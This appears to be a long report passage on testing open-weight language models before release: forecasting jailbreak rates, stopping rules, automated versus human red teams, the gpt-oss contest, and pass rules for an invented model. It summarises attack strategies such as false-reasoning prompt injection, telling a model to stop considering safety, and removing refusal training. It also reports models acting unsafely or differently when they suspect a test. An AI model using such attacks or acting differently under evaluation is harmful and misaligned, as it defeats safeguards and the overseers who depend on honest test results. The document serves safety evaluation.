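Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^4, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10^3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 would work about once in 180 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 49. The small test might have produced no harmful answers, but its results would still let us predict that an attacker who tries enough prompts will find a fairly reliable jailbreak.

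Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since it could separate a jailbreak that works once in 50 tries from one that works once in 500.

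Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt costs too much. A model could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues address this problem with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

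estimated probability = (1 / k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

The sum covers k sampled answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a success.

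The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests also predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. The method needs the weights, which a developer has, but they tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

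These forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and they checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They suggest that developers build the test from past usage and keep updating the forecast after launch. A developer that publishes weights can't update the forecast because it doesn't see the prompts people send to their own copies.

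### When to stop searching

A fixed computing limit applies the same search effort to every model, which makes it useful for comparisons. But the same limit can be ample for one attack and far too small for another. Nasr and colleagues note that the token-swapping method of Zou and colleagues takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to produce one short string. A limit of 10,000 queries would stop that method before it finished its twentieth step, but would allow a thousand ten-turn conversations.

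In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that the same attacker model, given the same number of queries, succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier attempts and revise its attack than when it made independent attempts (Best-of-N). The difference was especially large with many queries. A Best-of-N run that finds no successful attack is therefore weaker evidence that a model is robust than an equally long adaptive search that finds none.

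A spending limit is easier to budget for and lets a developer count very different attacks toward one total. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) includes the cost of choosing the next attack as well as the cost of running it, which makes the total more complete. However, one developer's spending is a poor guide to what many attackers can do. If the developer spends $50,000 and 1,000 people later spend $100 each, the attackers have spent twice as much in total, and only one of them has to succeed and post the result.

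Testers can also stop when the search has gone a set time without improving. This saves money, but the search may stall while the model still has weaknesses. In *Claudini*, agents without the full library of earlier attacks stopped improving well before they matched the agents that had it. In one run with the library, the most successful algorithm was the last of 100 versions, so a tester who stopped during an earlier lull would have missed it.

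The success rate alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the search is covering less ground. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an adaptive attacker over three runs. By the twelfth round, its attacks had lost 37% to 39% of their variety, while its success rate was still above the starting level. Part of the loss came from changes in attack length. Before accepting a plateau, a tester should restart with a different method and check whether the new search stalls in the same place.

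Matching the expected attacker is the rule that comes closest to answering the release question. The developer decides which attackers it is worried about, estimates their money, skill and time, and searches at least as hard as they would. OpenAI did something like this when it assumed a seven-figure computing budget for its tests of gpt-oss. But the developer may get the estimate wrong or choose one that suits it. A test that matches a hobbyist's effort is weak evidence about what a professional team could do, and once the weights are published, such a team can work for years, while the developer has only a few weeks. Matching one attacker also isn't enough when chance plays a large part, as the factor of 58 shows.

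For ordinary evaluations, testers can stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that tracks a range likely to contain the true success rate and stops testing when the range is narrower than the tester requires. In nine trials, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the final scores very little. When the estimated rate falls below 1%, the software treats the range as five times wider than it is, so that it keeps testing for rare successes. But the method assumes that the order of the results carries no information, which isn't true of an attack search, where each attempt builds on earlier ones. A developer could therefore use this rule to measure how reliably a known attack works, but not to decide that no attack exists.

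Deciding when to stop is simpler once a search has found a working attack. The system in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) stops searching for each type of weakness after confirming one example. This is sensible if one confirmed attack is enough to block release. A developer that plans to fix the weakness and test again needs to keep searching, because one example reveals little about how many other attacks would have worked.

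### Better attacks after release

A pass becomes weaker evidence as attack methods improve. The *Claudini* agents' algorithms beat earlier methods under the same computing limit, so a model that withstands attacks at a given computing budget today may fail at the same budget a few months later.

OpenAI's own models show how quickly protection can decline as attackers improve. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an attacker called GPT-Red, using about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, although OpenAI had trained the more recent ones against GPT-Red's predecessors. The work concentrated on prompt injection, so it doesn't show how fast protection against dangerous requests declines. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train its next hosted model, GPT-5.6, to resist such attacks, but a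 developer can't retrain copies of weights that people have already downloaded.

Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that compares two runs of the model to detect hidden instructions. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. Developers should assume that attackers will learn how an open-weight model's safeguards work, and should give the tester the same information.

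A pass becomes weaker evidence over time, so developers can require a model to withstand a stronger search than they expect attackers to run at first. Nobody has measured this decline well enough to say how much stronger the search should be. Developers should therefore report a pass with its date and the attack programs, versions and budgets used.

### Training the model on the test

If a developer trains a model on the attacks used in its release test, the model can pass without becoming much safer. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but when Nasr and colleagues used a search that adapted to the model, they succeeded 96% of the time. They also broke two other defences trained on known attacks in every case they tried.

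Safety filters show a similar gap between public and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why one filter's accuracy fell so much more than the other's.

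Training a model on attacks can also protect it against other kinds of attack if the training attacks are varied enough. *CHASE* (2026) criticises earlier work for training and testing on the same family of attacks. Its method trains on attacks found by reinforcement learning without fixed templates, and this also improved resistance to other kinds. But the resulting model refused too many harmless requests, particularly for fiction and role-play.

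Repeated testing can cause the same problem even if nobody trains on the attacks. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and a developer submits up to ten slightly different dangerous versions, stopping when one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The developer should record every attempt and keep some requests and attack methods secret from the people who train the model. It should add new secret requests and methods each time it uses the results to fix the model.

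### Models that detect tests

Many models can recognise signs that someone is testing them, such as an artificial scenario or an exam-like format. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or behave badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Evidence that this changes safety results is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks in conversation and in simulated robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other cases. Two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. This doesn't establish that suspicion made the models safer, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. One model's reasoning described the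 situation as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but concluded that the model was probably expected to do the task, and it went ahead.

Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are more informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, safety behaviour did change, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester can't rule out the problem just by reading the model's reasoning.

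*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that testers need to distinguish a model recognizing a test from it merely reacting to the prompt's format. In a release test, the team can present the same request in test-like and ordinary settings and compare the answers. It can also use the weights to weaken the signals of test awareness, then repeat the test. Removing refusals from a copy of the model prevents it from looking safer by refusing, but the copy might still underperform on questions about dangerous skills. A low score is more convincing when the team has also trained the copy to do well on those skills.

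### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that no search has tried, but existing proofs for language models cover narrow cases. SmoothLLM, the first method to offer a formal certificate against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead offers a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on measurements of particular attacks.

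*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines a model's responses to many copies of a prompt, each with parts removed. Its certificate covers every change to the prompt up to a set size, but gives no guarantee against larger changes or an entirely different prompt. In tests on Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

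Both defences depend on software that runs the model several times and combines the results, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave that software out. No known guarantee covers every possible prompt to a large language model. An unconditional guarantee against tampering is impossible, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could overwrite the weights completely. A proof could at most establish the minimum data and computing power an attacker would need to make the model dangerous, and nobody has proved such a minimum for a large language model.

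## Automated search and human red teams compared

Until automated jailbreaks became reliable in 2023, developers mostly had to rely on human testers to learn how people might misuse a model. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to attack its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs this work.

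Some testers are specialists the company invites for their knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. Others belong to academic groups or firms that sell red teaming. Public competitions and bounties are open to more people and pay for results instead of time.

### How people test a model

OpenAI's staff see a model's early results first and decide what the testers should look for. They ask what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed, then recruit people who can investigate. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misleading and biased images. The company also considers testers' ages, locations and languages. Testers may suggest risks that the staff missed.

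Testers may get an early model without safeguards, a later version with some safeguards, or the nearly finished product. Ahmad and colleagues caution that the partly protected version doesn't represent what the public will use. For an open-weight model, though, that version comes close to what the public gets, because someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training without the hosted service's filters. The version without safeguards resembles the copy an attacker would have after removing the refusals. Testers who attack only the finished hosted product may spend much of their time trying to get past its filters.

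OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions to discover new risks, and specific scenarios to check known ones. The testers record each prompt and reply, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. Staff then decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

OpenAI turns some of these records into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it gave testers' prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more of the same kind. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke the rules. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions without recruiting the testers again.

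The wording of the instructions can change what a tester finds, even if the tester is a machine. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises with human testers to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

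Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when the wording was in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined the harm. Human red teamers might respond to the wording differently than the attacker model did. But a developer could weaken an automated search by describing the harm poorly, so developers should try several versions of the instructions and publish them with the results.

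### Comparisons on the same targets

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 13 months of activity on Crucible, a website where people try to get language models to reveal secrets or break other rules. Their employer, Dreadnode, runs the site. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

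This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation, and one of their rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries would usually have counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the comparison is partly one of persistence.

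Two successful attacks on Crucible illustrate what each approach does well. One user got a model to reveal a secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a guessing game. An automated session failed 613 times to read a protected database table, more tries than most people would make, before succeeding with a slight misspelling of the table's name.

Nasr and colleagues compared people and automated search more directly in their work on 12 published defences. They held a public competition with more than 500 participants. The top prize was $8,000, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents with tools such as email. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and an automated search faced the same combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded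 in 69%.

However, up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the search ran only once on each, with a limit of 800 queries. Results varied a lot between runs, so restarting the search would probably have helped. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in about 90% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

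Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One automated run was therefore roughly as good as one dedicated competitor. But anyone can attack a published model, so the crowd's 100% success rate is a better guide to what would happen after release.

When Nasr and colleagues published these results in October 2025, human experts still routinely beat automated attackers. Automated attackers have improved since then. The clearest evidence comes from a competition held in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. They had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also keep any sign of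 it out of the agent's reply to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In their work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took scenarios from this competition, removed the human-written attacks and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 couldn't test its attacks first, it did about as well as the human competitors on average. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained for this work, did best.

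GPT-Red beat the average competitor, but an open competition attracts beginners as well as experts, so average success rates don't show whether it would beat the best entrants or all 464 together. The tool GPT-Red used to test its attacks could also report the probability the target assigned to each token, which competitors could not see. Still, the earlier advantage of human experts over automated search can no longer be assumed, at least for prompt injection.

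The comparisons also favour automation because a program could usually check whether an attack had worked, by looking for a secret in the reply or a forbidden action in the agent's records. An automated search improves quickly with such clear feedback. It is much harder to check whether a biological procedure would work in a laboratory, and none of these studies compared people and machines on that kind of task.

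### Who finds new attacks

A common criticism of automated search is that it only repeats attacks people have already invented. This fits the search that Nasr and colleagues used, which tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and false system messages. They noticed no completely new strategy. The reasoning models in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues also mostly kept to the list of persuasive techniques they received.

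*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that can propose its own attacks. It succeeded 78% of the time using only those attacks and 75% using only attacks that people developed. It succeeded more often using both (82% according to the paper's table, 86% according to its text), so the system's proposals were useful additions to the human attacks. These success rates don't measure how original the proposals were.

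GPT-Red offers stronger evidence of originality. During training it began producing text that resembled the target model's private reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. Wallace and colleagues call this attack independently novel, but acknowledge that other researchers found it at around the same time. People were using similar attacks by late 2025. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their competition, false reasoning had the highest success rate. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, whose training data may have included descriptions of such attacks, so it is uncertain how much of the method GPT-Red discovered without them.

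Automated attackers can evidently find kinds of attack that their developers did not give them, but there is less evidence that one has discovered an important kind of attack before any person did.

Most people don't invent new attacks either. After false reasoning, the most successful strategies in the 2025 competition were telling the model to stop thinking about safety and promising it rewards or threatening it, both already well known. Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, which worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They found five groups of these attacks, four of which each came from a single person. The largest group, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A competition may need hundreds of entrants mainly because the organisers can't tell beforehand which few will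 find such attacks.

### What people still add

Automated attackers got their best results in tests where somebody had already specified the harm and how to recognise it. Wallace and colleagues themselves note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Both points weigh against the claim, which some people now make, that automated attackers have made human testers unnecessary.

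Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it, which could help with fraud or impersonation. An automated attack search could have missed this because its judge would have been set up to detect other kinds of harm. Once people had noticed the problem, OpenAI could build an automated test for it.

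Outside experts can also improve tests of altered weights. METR's reviewers, for example, got OpenAI to correct a biology test that overestimated gpt-oss's ability. An automated search over ways to fine-tune the model could have run for weeks without revealing that error.

Human judgement is also useful after an attack appears to succeed. In *AgenticRed* (2026), five people checked 200 requests and replies that an automated judge had scored. The judge's precision was 0.91, so about 9% of the replies it marked as successful were not. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did far worse on a more difficult selection of replies. *AgenticRed*'s checkers only had to decide whether a jailbreak had worked, which takes less expertise than deciding whether dangerous instructions would work.

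As models improve, even specialists may find it harder to judge their answers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers will need more knowledge to recognise how risky an answer is. A model could eventually suggest a procedure that few people are qualified to evaluate. A developer testing for biological risk should therefore find experts early and give them enough time to check the model's answers, since a quick reading may not reveal whether a new method is sound.

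Unfamiliar languages present a similar problem. A machine can easily translate a harmful request into many languages, which is useful for finding gaps in refusal training. Judging the reply may require someone who knows the local politics or culture, particularly if the concern is incitement or harassment. Local knowledge matters less for a chemical weapon recipe, which is dangerous in any language. None of the comparisons above separates its results by language, and it would be unwise to assume that an attacker trained mainly in English works equally well in every language.

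### Coverage, cost and strain

An automated search can give every harmful request the same number of attempts, but people prefer some targets to others, which makes contest results harder to interpret. Competitors in the 2025 contest found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could choose which scenarios to focus on, so the other 24 may have been harder to attack or may have received fewer good attempts.

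For every model in that contest, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. The competitors had not run out of them, although some later ones reused earlier ideas. A developer should not assume that a crowd has found every successful attack just because it made hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Contest results are also difficult to repeat, because a second contest would attract different people who had learned from the first. Nasr and colleagues reported several cases in which adding a defence appeared to make a model easier to attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 29% of submissions succeeded without a defence called Spotlighting and 44% with it. The most likely explanation is that the two challenges drew different people or different amounts of effort. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier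 contest, OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it was because the organisers added it late, when competitors had already had time to practise on the other models.

Developers can save successful human attacks and replay them on new models, but these attacks can stop working on later models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the saved attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none of them really worked. GPT-Red could still break the model in similar scenarios, though in less than 4% of attempts. The old attacks are worth keeping as a quick check that a fixed weakness has not returned, but a model that passes this check still needs a search for new attacks.

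Attacks that beat a strong model are especially worth saving. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus. A company preparing to publish a small model could therefore begin testing with the attacks that beat its best hosted model. This evidence comes from prompt injection, so the company would need to check whether requests for dangerous information follow the same pattern.

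In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experts a total of about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on four models, or about $139 an hour. The work covered only one group of banking tasks. Gautam and colleagues argue that manual testing is too expensive to repeat as often as developers now update their systems. Their own two automated runs cost $116 in total, so $20,000 would pay for more than 300 such runs, though the comparison is rough because the attacks had different aims.

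Automation can also save a great deal of time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges on which leading models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people at some difficult tasks. However, none of these models solved more than 61% of the challenges. Automation can be expensive too, and few developers could afford to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red.

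A competition can collect attacks for less. The prizes in the 2025 contest came to about $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models and the website. The figure is low because most of the work earns no prize. Many of the attacks collected are near-copies, and only a few are new.

Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. They have to think like an abuser or a terrorist and may read disturbing material for hours. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Automation can take over much of the repetitive work, but people still have to read the worst answers, and a better search will find more of them. A developer should limit how long anyone spends reading such material and allow for that limit in the test's schedule.

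Successful attacks are dangerous to circulate. A human tester who discovers a jailbreak could sell or publish it, and the logs of an automated search may contain hundreds. Testers' findings and search logs both need strict access controls, particularly when the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

### The public challenge for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models and launched a public contest to find their weaknesses, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Entrants attacked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, which can run on most laptops with 16 GB of memory. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize fund for previously unidentified vulnerabilities. According to Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry per team, and ten winners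 would each receive $50,000. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants, with over 600 in the final ranking.

Nils Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* singles out a contest entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. that used false reasoning about an invented policy to get around the model's rules. Ye and Jasmine C. trained a classifier on the model's internal signals and found that the false reasoning registered much like the model's own reasoning. Durner reports that the attack also worked on OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

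The findings of the $500,000 contest could not affect OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, because the weights were already available when the contest began. The contest therefore cannot count as part of a release test, although OpenAI had tested gpt-oss before release in other ways, including malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI could use the findings to protect o4-mini, which it still controlled, or to train later models.

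Holding the contest first would have delayed publication by at least three weeks, plus the time needed to judge the entries. Entrants also couldn't have downloaded the weights, and some, such as Ye and Jasmine C., needed the model's internal signals for their analysis.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by splitting the work. It can let the public attack a hosted copy that has refusal training but no filters, and shut the contest down if someone finds a serious danger. The 2025 contests showed that hundreds of people can attack hosted models whose names are hidden. A few trusted testers can work with the weights on computers the developer controls. After publication, the developer can run a second contest to find problems that only a large number of people with the weights would notice, as long as it doesn't use that contest to justify having published.

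### Dividing the work

People should decide which harms to test for and write the first instructions, because an automated search can miss dangers it wasn't set up to find. Specialists should then explore the model freely for a while, with full information about its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers this information, and the case for doing so is even stronger when anyone will be able to study the model's weights.

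Automated search is better suited to the long middle stage of the test. It can try each request thousands of times, vary the attacks that specialists found, search for ways to alter the weights, and repeat all of this whenever the developer changes the model. If it stops making progress, a person should review its attempts and suggest a different approach. People, including specialists, then have to judge the model's answers that could decide the result.

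A developer that can afford only a few testers should look for people who have already found unusual attacks, perhaps in earlier competitions. A small group of them probably adds more to an automated search than many beginners, who would mostly repeat attacks the search can produce on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attacks from their seven experts and two automated systems on six models, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. A release test should count successes the same way, since an attacker who downloads the model can use any attack that works. The developer therefore doesn't need to know whether the people or the machines did better.

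## A release test from start to finish

Two government documents cover much of what a release test needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, covers attackers, red teams and security in more detail. Neither is a step-by-step test for open weights, so a developer has to combine them with research on tampering and add some steps of its own.

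Suppose a company wants to publish Tern, a model with 70 billion parameters that reads text and images. Tern and all its figures are invented.

### Freezing the model and naming the attackers

The company first stops training the version it intends to publish and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight files, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The guidelines don't call for a fingerprint, but software distributors commonly use one to show that a file is the one they checked.

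Without this step, the company may test one model and publish another. Wallace and colleagues ran their gpt-oss tests on a near-final version, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's model card, which come from the released version. They judged the two versions similar in capability, but resistance to jailbreaks may vary more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how vulnerable 12 models were to a set of adversarial prompts. Two halves of one model's results correlated at 0.935 or higher, while the results of two models trained with the same recipe correlated at only 0.767. If Tern's developer retrains the model, even in the same way, the old jailbreak results may no longer apply.

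Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. By the same reasoning, a compressed version of Tern for laptops would need its own test.

The company then decides which harms and attackers to test for. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends writing threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. Without these profiles, testers have no basis for deciding how much to spend, and may concentrate on the failures that are easiest to trigger.

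One of Tern's profiles is a novice who wants to make a known biological agent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and the company uses that definition. Another profile is a criminal group with $500,000 to spend. The novice couldn't retrain Tern but could download a copy that the group had altered, so the company has to test Tern's biology skills after the kind of tampering the group could afford.

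### Choosing the pass rule

The company should write the pass rule before anyone attacks the model. Otherwise it can look at the results and choose the threshold, the questions or the comparison that lets it release the weights. The UK AI Security Institute also wants the requirements to come first, and to name the attackers and any assumptions.

A vague rule leaves testers almost as much freedom as no rule. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, the researchers fixed the criteria before running any of the models reserved for the final test. The second version of the criteria still had to close five loopholes in the first, including one that could have produced a meaningless pass.

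A rehearsal can expose such loopholes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models. It then committed to the data, settings, exclusions and thresholds, and applied them to six models released later. Tern's developer could rehearse on its previous model in the same way.

The simplest pass rule is a limit on how often attacks succeed. For example, the model might be allowed to give usable help on no more than 5% of harmful requests. This rule is easy to measure and useful for comparing versions of a model. But few open-weight models are likely to pass if the test includes tampering because, according to *TamperBench*, even the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests. Passing a test without tampering offers little protection against anyone who can retrain the model.

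A floor on attack cost requires misuse to take at least a certain amount of time or money. Clymer and colleagues explain how to connect this cost to risk for a hosted assistant. They have red teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and record how long it takes them to evade the safeguards. Their model then assumes that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is how many they can make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. The function p gives the attacker's chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) or without them (pre). For example, an attacker who needs 200 answers and can make 10 requests a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 100 days, the attacker needs 120 days for the same chance of success, and many attackers would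 give up.

A cost floor is hard to meet for published weights because the attacker can remove the refusals once, or download a copy from somebody who has, and then ask as many questions as they like. If removing the refusals or getting a copy takes a day, the formula gives 21 days instead of 120. A cost floor makes more sense when the attacker would have to teach the model something it doesn't know. Even then, testers can't be sure they have found the route that takes the least work, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, testing every form of tampering would take too much computing.

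A stricter rule requires the model to lack the dangerous capability even after tampering. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The stricter rule suits open weights best because it doesn't depend on refusals. But somebody has to decide how much capability is dangerous, and a low score may only mean the testers were bad at training the model.

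The last option is to allow release if the model adds no material risk beyond existing models. Thinking Machines used this standard for Inkling. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or how easily it can be customised, would make dangerous skills easier to use, because two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker.

This standard avoids withholding a model when equally dangerous ones are already available. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If the best available model scores 40% on a test of dangerous skills and each of the next five releases beats the last by 9 points, the score reaches 85% without any developer exceeding a 10-point limit on each increase. The standard also needs a cutoff date for the models being compared. Some of the outside tests of gpt-oss left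 out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was finished.

Tern's developer combines three of these forms. Specialists write 400 questions about practical problems in work with dangerous organisms, using harmless ones as stand-ins. They advise that a model able to answer 60% could get a novice past the hardest steps. The company will withhold Tern in either of two cases:

- the altered copy might answer 50% or more of the questions;
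- it might beat the best downloadable model, altered with the same budget, by 10 points or more.

It will also hold Tern back for repair if jailbreaks make the unmodified model give usable help on more than 10 of 200 harmful requests. This limit mainly concerns people who can't modify a model or find a modified copy.

Setting the limit at 50% instead of 60% gives the company what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a margin of safety, which should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. Clymer and colleagues can accept a smaller margin because their developer can restrict access. In one of their simulations, the developer had promised to respond within one month of a universal jailbreak appearing, and risk took three months to cross the threshold. Tern's developer won't be able to restrict access once people have the weights.

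The word "might" in the rule means that the upper end of the 95% range must stay below the limit. Without this requirement, a developer can claim a pass on an inconclusive result. In one test of his defence, Russinovich set a limit of 0.10 on how much less helpful a model could become on harmless requests. His largest model scored 0.085, with a range of 0.059 to 0.111. He counted this as a pass but acknowledged that the range crossed the limit.

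If a downloadable rival already scores 65%, withholding Tern because of the 50% limit may protect very few people. The company could make an exception, but it would have to do so in writing and defend it publicly.

Outsiders also need to know that the rule existed before the results. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for gpt-oss, but METR had no way to check. Tern's developer could give the rule to an outside body on a recorded date, or publish a cryptographic hash of the rule and reveal the text later. Both options would let the company keep sensitive questions secret during the test, though neither comes from the guidelines.

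### Who runs the test

The company has the hardware and training software and knows Tern best, so it can test the model sooner and more thoroughly than anyone else. But it also wants to publish the weights. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality.

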